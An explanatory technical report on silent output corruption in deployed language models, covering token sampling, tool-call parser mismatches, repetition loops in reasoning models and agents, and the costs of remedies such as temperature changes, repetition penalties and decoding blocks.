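# Silent output corruption in deployed language models: repetition loops, malformed tool calls and wrong tokens after sound reasoning

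## How a model's decision becomes text or an executed command

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies deploy these models as chat assistants and as agents. In an agent, a surrounding program lets the model read files, run commands or query a database, then adds the results to the text the model reads. The output channel is the chain of fairly ordinary software that connects the network's computation to the user or the tool. One part picks each fragment of text, another turns the fragments into characters, another searches the result for commands, and another runs them.

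Silent output corruption occurs when the chain from a model's decision to its output delivers something broken without an error message. For example, a command may appear in the chat window and never run, a sentence may repeat until the reply hits its length limit, or a stray character may appear in otherwise correct code. In the more puzzling cases, the model seems to have already worked out the right answer. These failures can look identical to reasoning errors from the outside, but they may need only a small fix in the surrounding software, whereas bad reasoning needs a better model or prompt.

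### From a conversation to a sequence of tokens

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to raise a timeout in a settings file from 30 to 60 seconds. The program around the model, called the harness, stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and some content. The model reads a single sequence of tokens rather than a list. Tokens are units from a fixed vocabulary, such as words, parts of words, punctuation, spaces and sometimes single bytes. Vocabularies typically contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from one run to the next.

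The chat template turns the list of messages into a single token sequence, keeping them in order and inserting control tokens that mark where each message begins and whose it is. *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used model library, stresses that a chat model is still only continuing a token sequence, and that the control tokens give the sequence the structure of a conversation. Formats can differ even between two models trained from the same base. The wrong control tokens drastically reduce performance, and without the marker that opens the assistant's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

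The template also describes the available tools. DeepSeek's published template for DeepSeek-V3.1 lists each tool's name, description and parameters, followed by an instruction to write calls in an exact format: a marker that opens the group of calls, a marker that opens the single call, the tool's name, a separator, the arguments in JSON (a common notation for named values), and closing markers. The template also removes the reasoning text of earlier turns, so the model's input contains its past answers but not the reasoning that led to them.

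### Scores, probabilities and the choice of a token

With the context assembled, the network processes the sequence and produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The logit of token $i$ is $z_i = w_i^\top h + b_i$, where $h$ is the vector that the network has computed at the last position of the context, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are a vector and a constant that training fixed for that token. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

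$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring tokens and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal work an example with a customer-support agent choosing its next action. Three of their candidates, each treated as a single token for simplicity, have logits of 2.5 (look up the order), 1.35 (escalate the case) and 1.0 (ask for clarification). If these three were the whole vocabulary, the probabilities would be:

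| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.870 | 0.087 | 0.043 |
| 1.0 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 |
| 2.0 | 0.491 | 0.277 | 0.232 |

Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, here the order lookup, at any temperature, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking. Software that accepts a temperature of zero usually treats it as a request for greedy decoding, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero. In sampling, the software draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of the interval contains it. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.50 gives the lookup and a draw of 0.70 gives the escalation. So even when everything is working correctly, about one run in five escalates the case, although the model scored the lookup well above the escalation.

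The software appends the chosen token to the context, the network computes new logits, and the loop repeats until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a limit. Many current models generate reasoning text before the reply. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this reasoning is itself a generated token sequence. The same loop produces it one token at a time, and it becomes part of the context for everything generated after it.

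An operator can also limit which tokens can be chosen after the model has scored them. Constrained decoding, which some providers call strict mode, removes at each step every token that would break a given grammar or schema (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026). If a grammar ruled out escalation in the example, the probabilities of the two remaining candidates would become 0.818 and 0.182. Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of the output. *Tool Calling*, part of the documentation for the open-source model-serving program vLLM, promises a call that software can parse, "not a high-quality one". Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* recommends strict mode against parameters that the model has invented, though constraints can also cause faults.

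### A tool call is ordinary text

A language model cannot run anything. Hugging Face's *Tool use* is blunt about this: the model requests a call, and the developer's code has to carry it out and append the result to the history. The request is text in a format that the model learned in training. With plain words standing in for the tags of a real format, the edit to the settings file might look like this:

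```
BEGIN_CALL edit_file
path: settings.py
old_text: timeout = 30
new_text: timeout = 60
END_CALL
```

The first and last lines are tags, and the words before the colons are field names. The payload is the replacement text `timeout = 60`.

A detokeniser converts the generated tokens into characters. Then a parser searches the characters for the opening tag, reads the tool's name and the fields up to the closing tag, and passes a structured record to the harness. The harness runs the edit, receives a result such as "1 line replaced", and adds it to the list of messages. The template writes the whole list out again and the next step begins. In the notation of Hydari and Iqbal, the output $Y$ becomes an action $A = \mathrm{Parse}(Y)$, and the tool receives only $A$.

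The interface also labels each finished response with a stop reason. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing*, the documentation for another serving program, lists the label "tool_calls" for a response with a parsed call. Anthropic's interface uses "tool_use". Other labels mark responses that ended normally or reached the token limit.

Now change one word:

```
START_CALL edit_file
path: settings.py
old_text: timeout = 30
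new_text: timeout = 60
END_CALL
```

The text still contains the file, the old line and the new one, but a parser that searches for `BEGIN_CALL` finds no match. The skeleton parser that vLLM publishes for developers returns a flag for whether there was a call, a list of calls, and a field for ordinary content. Here the flag is false, the list is empty, and the entire text goes into the content field, so the harness has no call to run. The example loop in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* runs tools when the stop reason is "tool_use" and otherwise returns the response as final. With a loop like that, the user gets five lines of odd markup, the agent stops, and the file still has a timeout of 30. Claude Opus 4.8 has shown the same symptom, with commands printed in the chat and never run.

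Some parser faults are harder to spot because the tool still runs. Red Hat, which sells software for serving models, describes a parser that looks for the label "arguments", finds "parameters" instead, and passes on empty values, so the tool runs with the wrong input. It also describes a parser that keeps only the first of three calls and another that takes its arguments from the neighbouring reasoning text. Red Hat gives no counts, so its article is evidence that engineers know these faults but doesn't show how common they are. The detokeniser can also cause faults. A comment in vLLM's skeleton parser suggests switching off the removal of special tokens for tool calls, presumably because the parser can't find an opening marker that an earlier stage has deleted.

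### Failures that raise no error

A silent failure raises no error where the user or the system would look for one. In Anthropic's API, a failed request returns an error with an HTTP status code in the 400s or 500s, while every successful response includes a stop reason that records why generation ended. The stop reason doesn't measure the quality of the content, and a response with a tool call that the parser missed can be labeled as a normal finish.

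Silence depends on where someone looks. The wrong tag is in plain view in a log of the raw output. A reply cut off at the token limit is loud to a harness that checks for the "max_tokens" label, and silent to one that does not. (Anthropic advises checking every time, yet its short example loop for tool use would return a truncated reply as the final answer.)

When the harness detects a bad call and lets the model continue, the damage is often small. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), a study of vision-language models that act in an environment, separates missing calls, calls that the parser cannot read, and calls that parse but violate the tool's schema. All 1,351 runs in which Qwen3-VL-2B made a format error later returned to a valid format. No model had more than 60 of the 1,503 episodes (4.0%) stay malformed to the end. The models could recover because these runs continued after the error,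 whereas a harness that treats a missing call as a finished answer gives the model no later turn in which to correct it.

Degenerate repetition is output that repeats the same tokens, phrases or calls without progress. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that the probability of a phrase rises each time the phrase repeats, so a loop strengthens itself. Greedy decoding is especially prone to loops, but *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that transcribe documents, argues against treating degeneration solely as a decoding failure and also points to repetition in the training data. An unbroken loop typically runs until the token limit, so it gets the same stop reason as a legitimate answer that needed more room.

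### What "reasoning intact" means

Calling a fault an output fault requires evidence that the model formed the right answer or action. When that evidence exists, this report describes the reasoning as intact. The evidence can take three forms: the reasoning text states the answer, the payload contains it, or the model outputs it when an engineer changes only the output channel.

A statement in the reasoning text is the easiest evidence to find. If the reasoning ends with "set the timeout to 60" and the reply sets it to 600, the correct value was in the context when the model generated the wrong one. But the computation behind the final tokens may not have used it. Reasoning text is an imperfect record because the model generates it in the same token loop as everything else, and no step in that loop compares it with what the network computed internally. It can omit whatever drove the answer,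 or present a tidy derivation of a conclusion the network reached another way. Hindsight can also mislead readers, because a long trace may consider several values and someone who knows the right one will notice the sentence that contains it. A missing statement is weak evidence that the model had not computed the right answer, since a model can produce a correct answer with no visible reasoning.

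A correct payload is better evidence about the action itself. In the failed edit above, anyone can copy the replacement line into the file by hand and test whether the program works, without interpreting the reasoning text. The payload does not show where the wrong tag came from. It is also weaker evidence when the corruption falls inside it. If a stray character lands in the middle of the code, someone must repair the code before testing it, and the repair depends on their judgement about what the model was going to write.

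An empty list of tool calls can mean that the model gave up or that it wrote a correct edit under the wrong tag, and only the raw output shows which. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents under disturbance, would count both cases as an "omitted tool call", which it defines as text from which no version of its parser could extract a call. Its typical example is an apology that the tool seems to have timed out.

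Recovery after a fix is experimental evidence of where a failure occurred. The strongest test runs a corrected parser on a saved output. The tokens are unchanged, so if the edit now executes, the payload was sound and the mismatch between tag and parser stopped it. Rerunning the model gives weaker evidence. A second sample may succeed by luck, so both the original and new settings need many runs. Changing the temperature also alters early tokens and the reasoning that follows, so the second run may have solved the problem anew instead of delivering the first solution properly. Success under a new setting shows that the model can produce the right answer, but not that it had done so in the failed run.

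### Where corruption can enter

The wrong tag in the failed edit could have come from six places: the learned weights, the context, token selection, numerical execution, the template and parser, or the harness. Hydari and Iqbal use a similar list of layers to explain variation between runs. They reasonably leave out the learned weights, which are fixed and so do not vary between runs, but the weights matter a good deal for corruption.

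Training may have given `START_CALL` the highest score in some contexts. vLLM's documentation warns that the smaller Llama models frequently fail to produce calls in the correct format. It also attributes the poor tool calls of the Hermes 2 Theta models to the merge step used to create them. This kind of fault is in the weights, so it is present on every host that runs the model, and greedy decoding reproduces it consistently.

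Text in the context can cause a model to produce wrong output even when its weights are sound. If an earlier message contains `START_CALL`, the model may copy it. Anthropic documents a related effect in Claude. When developers add a line of user text after every tool result, Claude follows the pattern in the history and ends its turn so that the user can speak next. The developer receives an empty reply labeled as a normal finish.

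Because tokens are sampled at random, the output sometimes includes one that the model scored as unlikely, and a long output gives this more chances to happen. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being a damaging choice, a 1,000-token reply would have about a 63 percent chance of containing at least one. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the incoherence of unrestricted sampling to the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens together hold too much of the probability. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total.

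Greedy decoding can produce different text from the same model and prompt because computers round the results of additions. The order in which a chip adds numbers therefore changes the last digits of a logit, and that order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests share the batch. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show where two greedy runs diverged. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent; in the other "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64. After such a swap, the rest of the text differs too. Across twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the AIME'24 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in the 16-bit format bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The set has only 30 problems, which exaggerates the variation, but accuracy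 clearly varied less in 32-bit arithmetic.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes the token a model picks. They ran a half-billion-parameter model over the same sequences alone and in batches of 32. As a control, they ran the sequences alone twice and found no differences. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 greedy choices, all among the 1,405 steps where the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart. So ordinary rounding swaps tokens with nearly equal scores, and both are usually plausible continuations. It could produce the wrong tag if the model was already close to undecided between the two. A token that makes no sense in its place is more likely to come from sampling a low-probability token, or from a bug in the code that computes or ranks the scores.

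The template and the parser must use the same format for tool calls. If the template describes calls that open with `START_CALL` but the parser expects `BEGIN_CALL`, the parser will miss a call even when the model has followed its instructions exactly. Red Hat describes how this mismatch can appear suddenly when a team switches to a cheaper model or a vendor slightly changes a model's format. A parser written for the old format then stops finding calls, but the logs show no errors. Smaller errors can also occur in the input. Hugging Face warns that a tokeniser can add its special tokens a second time to text that the template has already marked up, which hurts performance but doesn't stop the model from running.

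The harness is the last component to handle the model's output, and it also builds the next context. It can alter a tag while cleaning up the text for display, before the parser reads it. It can also run a call and lose the result, or treat a reply that ended partway through a call as complete. These errors go back into the message list. If a file edit was never applied, for example, the model will reason correctly from a context that doesn't show the file is unchanged.

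## Repetition loops: from repeated phrases to agents that repeat a failed call

A language model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output, so a phrase it has already generated twice can make a third repetition more likely. This influence is usually useful. An agent that edits `settings.py` has to write the same file name in every call, and a program has to spell a variable the same way on each line. Training rewards a model for finding an earlier passage that resembles the current one and continuing it the same way. One known mechanism is the induction head, a component that matches the latest tokens against earlier text and raises the score of whatever followed them last time. Degenerate repetition occurs when the model uses this same copying ability where the text should move on.

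### How a repeated phrase strengthens itself

Holtzman and colleagues found in 2019 that each time a model repeats a phrase, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. The same happens with whole sentences. According to Gumaan's *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), Xu, Liu and colleagues showed in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) that each further copy of a sentence raised the chance of another. They proposed penalizing repetition during training.

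*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier position contributes to the next prediction. In an open 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, most of the attention went to the first few tokens of the context and to the most recent ones. Once the recent stretch consists of copies, nearly all the nearby evidence favours another copy. When a loop began, the top logit rose abruptly and the other tokens' share of the probability fell abruptly towards zero. Deep in a loop, the network's internal vectors for the same word were almost identical from one repetition to the next, so each repetition started from nearly the same state as the last. These observations of loops in progress fit the copying explanation well, but they don't show that a different attention pattern would have ended the loop.

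Simple arithmetic shows why a small rise in confidence matters so much. Suppose that a loop continues with probability $p$ at the end of each pass. The chance that it lasts exactly $k$ passes is $p^{k-1}(1-p)$, and its expected length is

$$E[N] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,p^{k-1}(1-p) = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

At $p = 0.9$, the loop lasts 10 passes on average, which a reader might mistake for clumsy writing. At $p = 0.999$, it lasts 1,000 passes on average. If the repeated phrase is ten tokens long, that produces 10,000 tokens, enough to reach many output limits.

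The formula holds $p$ fixed, but in a real loop $p$ tends to rise. With $p$ fixed at 0.9, every loop eventually ends, and more than half end within seven passes. Suppose instead that the chance of escape is 10 percent after the first pass and halves after each further one. The probability of never escaping is then $0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times \dots$, or about 0.81, and a model that doesn't escape in the first few passes probably never will.

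### Why reasoning models loop

Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with models that generate long reasoning text. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, suggest that this text is prone to loops because it contains so much backtracking and rechecking. They ran open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if the same 30-unit sequence appeared at least 20 times.

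At low temperature every model looped. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76 percent of its responses, and the 32-billion version in 37 percent. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the outputs of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30 percent of responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4 percent. If the small model had learned the larger one's behaviour perfectly, it would loop about as rarely. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping, and they demonstrate two ways such errors produce loops.

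The first involves a step that is hard to learn. Suppose that at some point in a proof the training text goes back to an earlier fact with probability $p$ and takes the correct next step with probability $1-p$. The correct step depends on the problem, and the student can't tell $n$ kinds of problem apart. Its best prediction gives probability $p$ to going back and $(1-p)/n$ to each of the $n$ possible steps. With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, going back gets 0.30 and each forward step gets 0.14. Greedy decoding then goes back every time, even though the training text moved forward 70 percent of the time. The same happens with $n = 3$, where each forward step gets 0.23.

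Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in a small network trained to navigate a star-shaped graph. A path led from the start node to a hub with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. With greedy decoding, the network moved back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.48 percent of trials, below the 20 percent expected from choosing a branch at random. In a variant whose training walks also went down wrong branches, a temperature of 1 raised accuracy to about 72 percent, but the walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

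The second mechanism can cause loops even without a hard step. The researchers trained the network on walks that chose among the five branches at random and tried again after each dead end. The network learned nearly equal probabilities for the branches, but its small errors persisted, so the same option ranked first on 80 percent of consecutive visits to the hub. Greedy decoding therefore kept returning to the same one or two branches, and accuracy was 44 percent. At the positive temperatures the researchers tried, accuracy rose to about 99 percent. A little randomness nearly eliminates this kind of loop but only shortens the first kind.

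Traces from a real model resemble both mechanisms. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings of letters correctly, derived the same simple fact several times, and then repeated a single statement endlessly. The researchers gave its teacher model the text from just before the final loop, and the teacher made substantial progress with greedy decoding. So that text did not make every model loop, and the student probably lacked the next step. On another problem, the student reached a contradiction, restarted, and made the same mistake, which led to the same contradiction. Neither trace gives evidence that the model had formed the right answer and then failed to output it.

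Duan and colleagues found a similar order of events in what they call statement loops. The reasoning stalled well before any sentence repeated word for word, with the model cycling through differently worded sentences that had nearly the same content. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before the exact repetition started.

Numerical loops look different. They also occur in base models, which have had no training in extended reasoning, and they typically arise in calculations whose correct output is itself repetitive, such as a long string of zeros in a decimal expansion. Here every digit can be right until the point where the model should have stopped. Guo and colleagues, whose work Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, summarises, saw this in a bare copying task. Given a string of 300 identical characters to copy, Qwen3.5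 wrote 79,984 characters in one case and 224 in another. The surrounding text looks the same at every position in such a string, so the model has little to tell it how far it has got. This comes closer to an output fault than a stalled proof does, because the content is correct and only the count is wrong. (Numerical faults in a serving stack, such as Anthropic's in August and September 2025, can produce repeated characters by another route.)

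### How often recent models loop

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 prompts, to compare models. Some ask for high-precision arithmetic, such as long division and square roots, and others pose recursive problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi or logical paradoxes. The table gives the share of responses that looped, with reasoning mode on for models that have one.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | All loops on LoopBench | All loops on AIME 2025 |
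|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.14% | 44.86% | 62.00% | 6.67% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.90% | 12.00% | 41.90% | 3.33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.43% | 4.29% | 30.72% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 18.57% | 4.86% | 23.43% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.71% | 8.72% | 22.43% | 3.33% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.00% | 1.28% | 12.28% | 3.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.00% | 0.29% | 5.29% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.43% | 0.29% | 4.71% | 0% |

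The researchers chose tasks that provoke loops and used a system prompt that forbids skipping any step, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a single loop accounts for 3.33 percentage points. The table includes only models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates can't be applied to the frontier models of late 2026. The results do show that strong commercial models of 2025 could still loop, and when they did, it was almost always on digits.

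Reported loop rates depend on the test setup as well as the model. Pipis and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen looped in 37 percent of low-temperature AIME responses. Duan and colleagues, who used other decoding settings and another definition of a loop, found that the same model looped on 6.67 percent of AIME 2025 problems.

Transcription is a more everyday test and takes little reasoning, since the correct text is on the page. *DharmaOCR* includes a benchmark of 496 pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. Without further training, olmOCR-2-7B looped until the token limit on 1.41 percent of pages, Qwen3-VL-8B on 5.65 percent, DeepSeek-OCR on 21.98 percent and Gemma 3 4B on 33.96 percent. These figures come from a company promoting its own models for the same job, and some of the other models may have been trained on little Portuguese.

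### Agents that repeat a call they have just seen fail

An agent can repeat an entire action. In one of Gumaan's test runs, a small Qwen model converted 88 kilometres to miles correctly and then tried to save the result with a call that the runtime rejected. The harness added the failed call and the error message to the context, as nearly all harnesses do. The model wrote the identical call at every remaining step.

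The obvious explanation is that a small model doesn't understand the error message. Gumaan's experiment tests this against another explanation, in which the model copies the failed call because its text is now in the context. Let $C$ be the context before the attempt, $a$ the call that fails, $o$ the error message, and $\pi$ the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text. The corrective gain is

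$$G(a) = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o))$$

where $\oplus$ means that the harness appends the call and the message to the context. If the error record works as intended, the failed call becomes less likely and $G$ is positive. A negative $G$ means that recording the failure has made the same failure more likely.

To separate copying from understanding, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message, $o_0$, which acknowledged the call without reporting success or failure. This splits the change into two parts:

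$$-G(a) = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_0))}{\pi(a \mid C)}}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o))}{\pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_0))}}_{\text{meaning of the error}}$$

The first part measures the effect of the call's presence alone. The second measures the additional effect of the report that the call failed, and this effect should be strongly negative.

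Gumaan tested six instruction-tuned models from four families (SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2), with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. One environment was a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Gumaan created the failing calls by altering correct ones in fixed ways, such as removing an argument or misspelling a tool name, so every model faced the same mistakes. In the other environment, which three of the models attempted, the task was to repair Python functions that Gumaan had broken with small edits, and the error messages came from the Python interpreter.

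The gain was negative for every model in both environments. On the office tasks it averaged −17.38 in natural-log units, or about −1.03 per token, which makes each token of the failed call roughly 2.8 times as likely. Copying accounted for 83 percent of the change. The meaning of the error also made the failed call more likely on the office tasks, perhaps because an error message names the tool and the argument again. In program repair it made the failed call slightly less likely, so those models made some use of the error, but copying had a much larger effect.

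Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four candidates, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. With greedy decoding, the models produced the exact failed call on an average of 19 percent of items after the failure and on none before it. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the call on 43, 41 and 27 percent of items, Qwen2.5-0.5B on 3 percent, and the Qwen3 and Llama models never did. A large rise in probability doesn't always make the failed call the top choice.

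Making the error message terse, or detailed with a hint, barely changed the probability of repetition. An error that quoted the failed call raised the log-probability of repetition by a further 0.71, and a second identical failure raised it by 3.33. Most of the effect disappeared when the harness recorded a different wrong call as having failed, even though that call shared many tokens with the one under test. This supports the copying explanation, because a general tendency to repeat after any failure would have persisted when the recorded call changed.

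Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task, under six versions of the harness:

| What the harness did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept both, with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
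| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Kept both, and blocked the failed string in decoding | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used the description and the block together | 33% | 7% | 4% |

In the probability measurements, replacing the string with a description such as "an argument was badly formatted" eliminated 76 percent of the harmful effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed did at least as well, so the benefit came mostly from removing the string, not from the wording. In the free runs, the description halved exact repeats, although the uncertainty interval for that change just reached zero. Blocking the string during decoding produced the clearest reduction. The instruction not to repeat had no detectable effect on the probability of repetition, and its apparent effect on repeats in the free runs was within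 the noise.

Deleting the failed step and trying again gave the worst result. This restores the exact context that produced the failure, and greedy decoding gives the same output for the same context. With random sampling, the retry might produce a different call.

None of the harnesses that acted on the failed string solved more tasks than the standard one. The instruction did, with 14 tasks solved against 10, but Gumaan leaves the reason open. (Gumaan later writes that the description raised task success and that the instruction increased repetition, but the paper's table shows the opposite on both points.) If the model had already formed a correct call and only copying kept it from making that call, removing the string should have rescued some tasks. It didn't, and the model still had to find a better call. About 18 percent of its actions were ordinary prose instead of calls. The experiment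 establishes a cause of repetition in small models, but it doesn't show that their reasoning was intact.

It is also weak evidence about large models. Within each family, the bigger model showed a weaker effect, mainly because it copied less. Gumaan fitted a line that reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters but warned against trusting it, because leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Copying from the context may still matter in frontier models in other forms, such as when Claude Opus 4.8 imitates broken tool calls from earlier in a conversation.

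### Loops on problems that a model can solve

A loop on a problem that the model normally solves would be better evidence of an output fault. In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) produced such loops by changing how tokens were selected, while keeping the prompt and weights the same. Whenever the model's top-scoring token would have started a new word, their software took the next-best token instead.

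With interference, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved only 16 percent of the grade-school arithmetic problems in GSM8K that it had solved without it. The figure was 48 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 90 percent for Gemma-3-12B-it. Kamijo and colleagues inspected 64 of the Llama model's failures and found repetition loops, answers that trailed off without a conclusion and, less often, confident wrong answers. They don't report how many fell into each group. Doubling the token limit to 1,024 left the Llama model's results practically unchanged, so the limit was not the main problem.

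Their published example asks for the average of two eating times. In the normal run, the model worked out that the dog takes 20 minutes, averaged this with 30, and got 25. In the disturbed run, it wrote "The average is (2/3)60. 60/2 = 30. 30/2 is 15" and kept returning to the same fragments. The reasoning in the printed loop is also wrong. It halves 60 and then halves the result, instead of adding the two times and dividing by two, and neither 20 nor 25 appears. The excerpt starts partway through the response, so the model may have written something correct earlier, but nothing printed suggests that it did.

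This outcome is hard to interpret because the software altered word choices throughout the response, including in the working, and the altered words became context for every later step. A forced word near the beginning could therefore have ruined the calculation before the loop began. The normal run shows that the model can solve the problem, but not that it had solved it in the run that looped. A cleaner test would disturb only the final answer.

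The experiment shows that a change in token selection alone can make a model produce degenerate output. Such output doesn't always repeat exactly. In a second example, the model kept breaking the number 216 into longer sums (200+16, then 200+10+6, then 200+10+5+1) until it reached the limit.

### An agent that announced its action and never took it

A user's post, *Agent thinking loop error*, describes a Discord bot that looped instead of making a tool call. When the user asked which Apple apps it could access, the bot posted its internal reasoning into the chat and then filled the channel with the lines "(I'll execute). (Running). (Okay)." in varying order until the user stopped it by hand. The post doesn't identify the model.

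At least two things went wrong. The model generated a loop, and some part of the software displayed reasoning text that users don't normally see. In the repeated lines, the model announces an action but gives no tool name or arguments. An engineer would have nothing to extract and run, so the loop itself doesn't show that the model had formed a usable call.

When asked, the bot attributed the loop to hesitation over a complicated check of several programs, and said it had kept reassuring itself until the pattern took over. Its claim that the pattern grew more probable agrees with the experiments above, but it is also a standard description of loops, which a model could reproduce from its training data whatever had happened in this case. Its claim about worry and hesitation has even less support. The model had no record of its earlier logits or internal vectors, and it generated the explanation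 afterwards from the visible conversation. Saved token probabilities, or reruns from just before the first repetition, would be much better evidence of the cause.

### Remedies and what they cost

Raising the temperature makes a model more likely to leave a loop on each pass. If a loop has one possible exit and the odds of continuing are 999 to 1 at temperature 1, its expected length is 1,000 passes. At temperature 2 the odds fall to their square root, about 32 to 1, and the expected length drops to about 33 passes. At temperature 0.5 the odds are squared, and the expected length is about a million passes. A higher temperature also makes unlikely tokens more common in the rest of the response, which is risky in a calculation or a tool call. Duan and colleagues still found numerical loops at temperature 1.0. Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap, because a model that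 hasn't learned the right next step takes longer to find it even when it no longer loops.

A repetition penalty counters loops directly by lowering the logits of tokens that have already appeared, but it penalizes necessary repeats as well as pointless ones, and code contains many necessary repeats. Suppose a Python function has used the variable `total` six times and the next line should return it. The model gives `total` a logit of 9.0 and `sum` a logit of 7.5. A penalty of 0.3 for each earlier use lowers the logit for `total` by 1.8 to 7.2, so greedy decoding writes `return sum`. The line is valid Python because `sum` is a built-in function, so the program returns the wrong object without raising an error at that point.

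Kamijo and colleagues' results suggest that code tolerates replaced tokens poorly. When they forbade the top token at every word, every model scored zero or almost zero on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, because a keyword such as `return` has no synonym. This intervention is far harsher than a typical penalty, so the results don't show how much a penalty harms code in practice.

Gumaan's block is much narrower. It forbids only the last token of a string that has already failed, and only when all the preceding tokens match, so a corrected call can begin like the failed one. It adds no tokens and very little computation. But it can't supply a better call. In the run with the distance conversion, the blocked model kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. A block would also prevent an identical retry when that is the right response, for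 example after a temporary network failure.

Training can address the cause more directly. In their graph experiment, Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to favour unvisited branches, and looping under greedy decoding disappeared. It is unclear how well this would carry over to real reasoning text, where an unexplored branch is much harder to define.

*DharmaOCR* reports results from practical models. Its developers first trained each model on correct transcriptions. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of outputs and shifts probability from the rejected one to the preferred one, with looping outputs among the rejected examples. The largest relative improvement, which they report as 87.6 percent, was for Nanonets-OCR2-3B, where the share of pages that looped fell from 1.61 to 0.20 percent, or from eight pages to one on a 496-page benchmark. The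 result for Gemma 3 4B is statistically firmer, as its looping pages fell from about 80 to 20.

The initial training on correct transcriptions raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's loop rate from 0.60 to 3.23 percent of pages. The preference step then cut it to 1.41 percent but lowered the transcription score from 0.819 to 0.793. The method also required 49,170 preference pairs and access to the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have.

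An operator who can't retrain the model can still stop a response when a detector finds repeated text, and retry. Gumaan's experiment implies that the retry should use a different context or different random draws.

### Loops as a load on the service

A looping response uses far more computation than a normal one and can affect other users. A server handles many requests at once and keeps data in memory for every token of each one. A response that runs to the length limit holds a growing share of that memory for a long time, which leaves room for fewer simultaneous requests. In some of the *DharmaOCR* tests, one looping request nearly doubled the processor time and cost of serving a whole set of requests.

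In an agent, each repeated call also makes the model process the context again, because the harness sends it back at every step. In Gumaan's runs with the standard harness, the model generated an average of 67 tokens per task but processed 2,764 tokens of context. A repeated call may also add charges from an external service or use up a rate limit.

Someone who deliberately induces loops could therefore exhaust a service's capacity, a risk that Duan and colleagues acknowledge. Operators can defend against this as they do against other requests that use a lot of compute, by limiting output length, running time and the number of agent steps, and by setting quotas for each user. These limits contain the damage even when nobody knows why a loop began, but a limit set too low will also cut off long answers that are making progress.

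## Claude Opus 4.8: commands printed in the chat and never run

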